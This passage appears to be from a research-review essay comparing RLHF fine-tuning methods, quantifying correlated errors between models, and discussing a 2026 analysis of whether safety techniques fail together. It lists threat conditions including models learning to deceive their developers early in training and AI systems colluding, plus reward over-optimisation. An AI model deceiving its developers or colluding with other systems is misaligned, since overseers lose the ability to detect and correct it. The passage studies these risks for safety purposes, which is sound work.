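In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), by contrast, DPO outperformed PPO because PPO severely over-optimised its reward model. The two papers' results differ on which method is better, but in both the methods had different weaknesses.

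These differences don't contradict the inequality. DPO doesn't use PPO's reward model, so the two methods have somewhat different optima. Neither comparison measured how far the policies were from the frontier, and the benchmark by Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggests the distance could be large.

### Failing equally often and failing together

A developer who uses one method to back up another needs to know how often both fail on the same prompt. Knowing that they have equal failure rates isn't enough to work this out. Suppose two methods follow the same policy, and each fails half the time on every prompt. If they draw their responses independently, both fail on 25% of prompts. Now suppose the policy always fails on half the prompts and never on the rest. Each method still fails 50% of the time, but both fail on the same prompts, so the backup never helps.

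When two responses to the same prompt are drawn independently from one policy, the probability that both fail, averaged over prompts, is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rate across prompts. The same is approximately true when the responses come from two methods very close to the same optimum. Using the second method as a backup is then about as helpful as drawing another response from the first, and in either case the developer needs some way to recognise a failure.

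For two systems with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that both are wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂)].

If two systems have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and 5% of the time when the worse system makes all of the better system's errors.

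Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge the same true and false claims. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher for different families. The share also depended on accuracy, and it ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models.

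*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. Two policies fine-tuned from the same reference with the same reward have even more in common, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of two unrelated models.

Shared errors are hard to find without known answers. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the test can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers.

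### Shared failures among safety techniques

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, presented at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Dung and Mai (2026) ask whether a much wider set of safety techniques would fail together. They start from defence in depth, the practice of using several protections in case some fail. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Even a moderate correlation makes a large difference. With two such protections and a correlation of 0.26, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives a joint failure rate of 3.3%, compared with 1% under independence.

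Dung and Mai consider seven techniques and seven conditions that might defeat them. RLHF, RLAIF (which replaces human feedback with feedback from an AI) and weak-to-strong generalisation (in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) have almost the same vulnerabilities. All three could fail if:

- capabilities advance very far or very suddenly
- models learn to deceive their developers early in training
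- narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more broadly
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- models generalise dangerously from their safety training.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation could also fail if AI systems collude. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap in failures to the training pipeline these techniques share.

The techniques with different weaknesses tend to be harder to use. Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, avoids most of these failure conditions but would probably be less capable than its competitors. Iterated amplification, in which people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, would be expensive. Representation engineering, which detects and changes concepts inside a model, is cheap and shares few of RLHF's weaknesses, but it could fail if a model becomes deceptive early. Debate,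 in which AI systems argue before a human judge, might expose such deception. According to Dung and Mai's table, combining debate with representation engineering would leave only dangerous generalisation uncovered, if the two techniques are compatible.

Dung and Mai judged each combination of technique and condition by reasoning about it, without measuring correlations, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some of their judgments are inconsistent. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

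The table's categories are also much broader than individual fine-tuning algorithms. PPO, DPO and best-of-N can all learn from the same human preferences, so all three would probably fall under RLHF. If people can't recognise false claims in the answers they compare, all three methods inherit the error, whether or not they are near the frontier.
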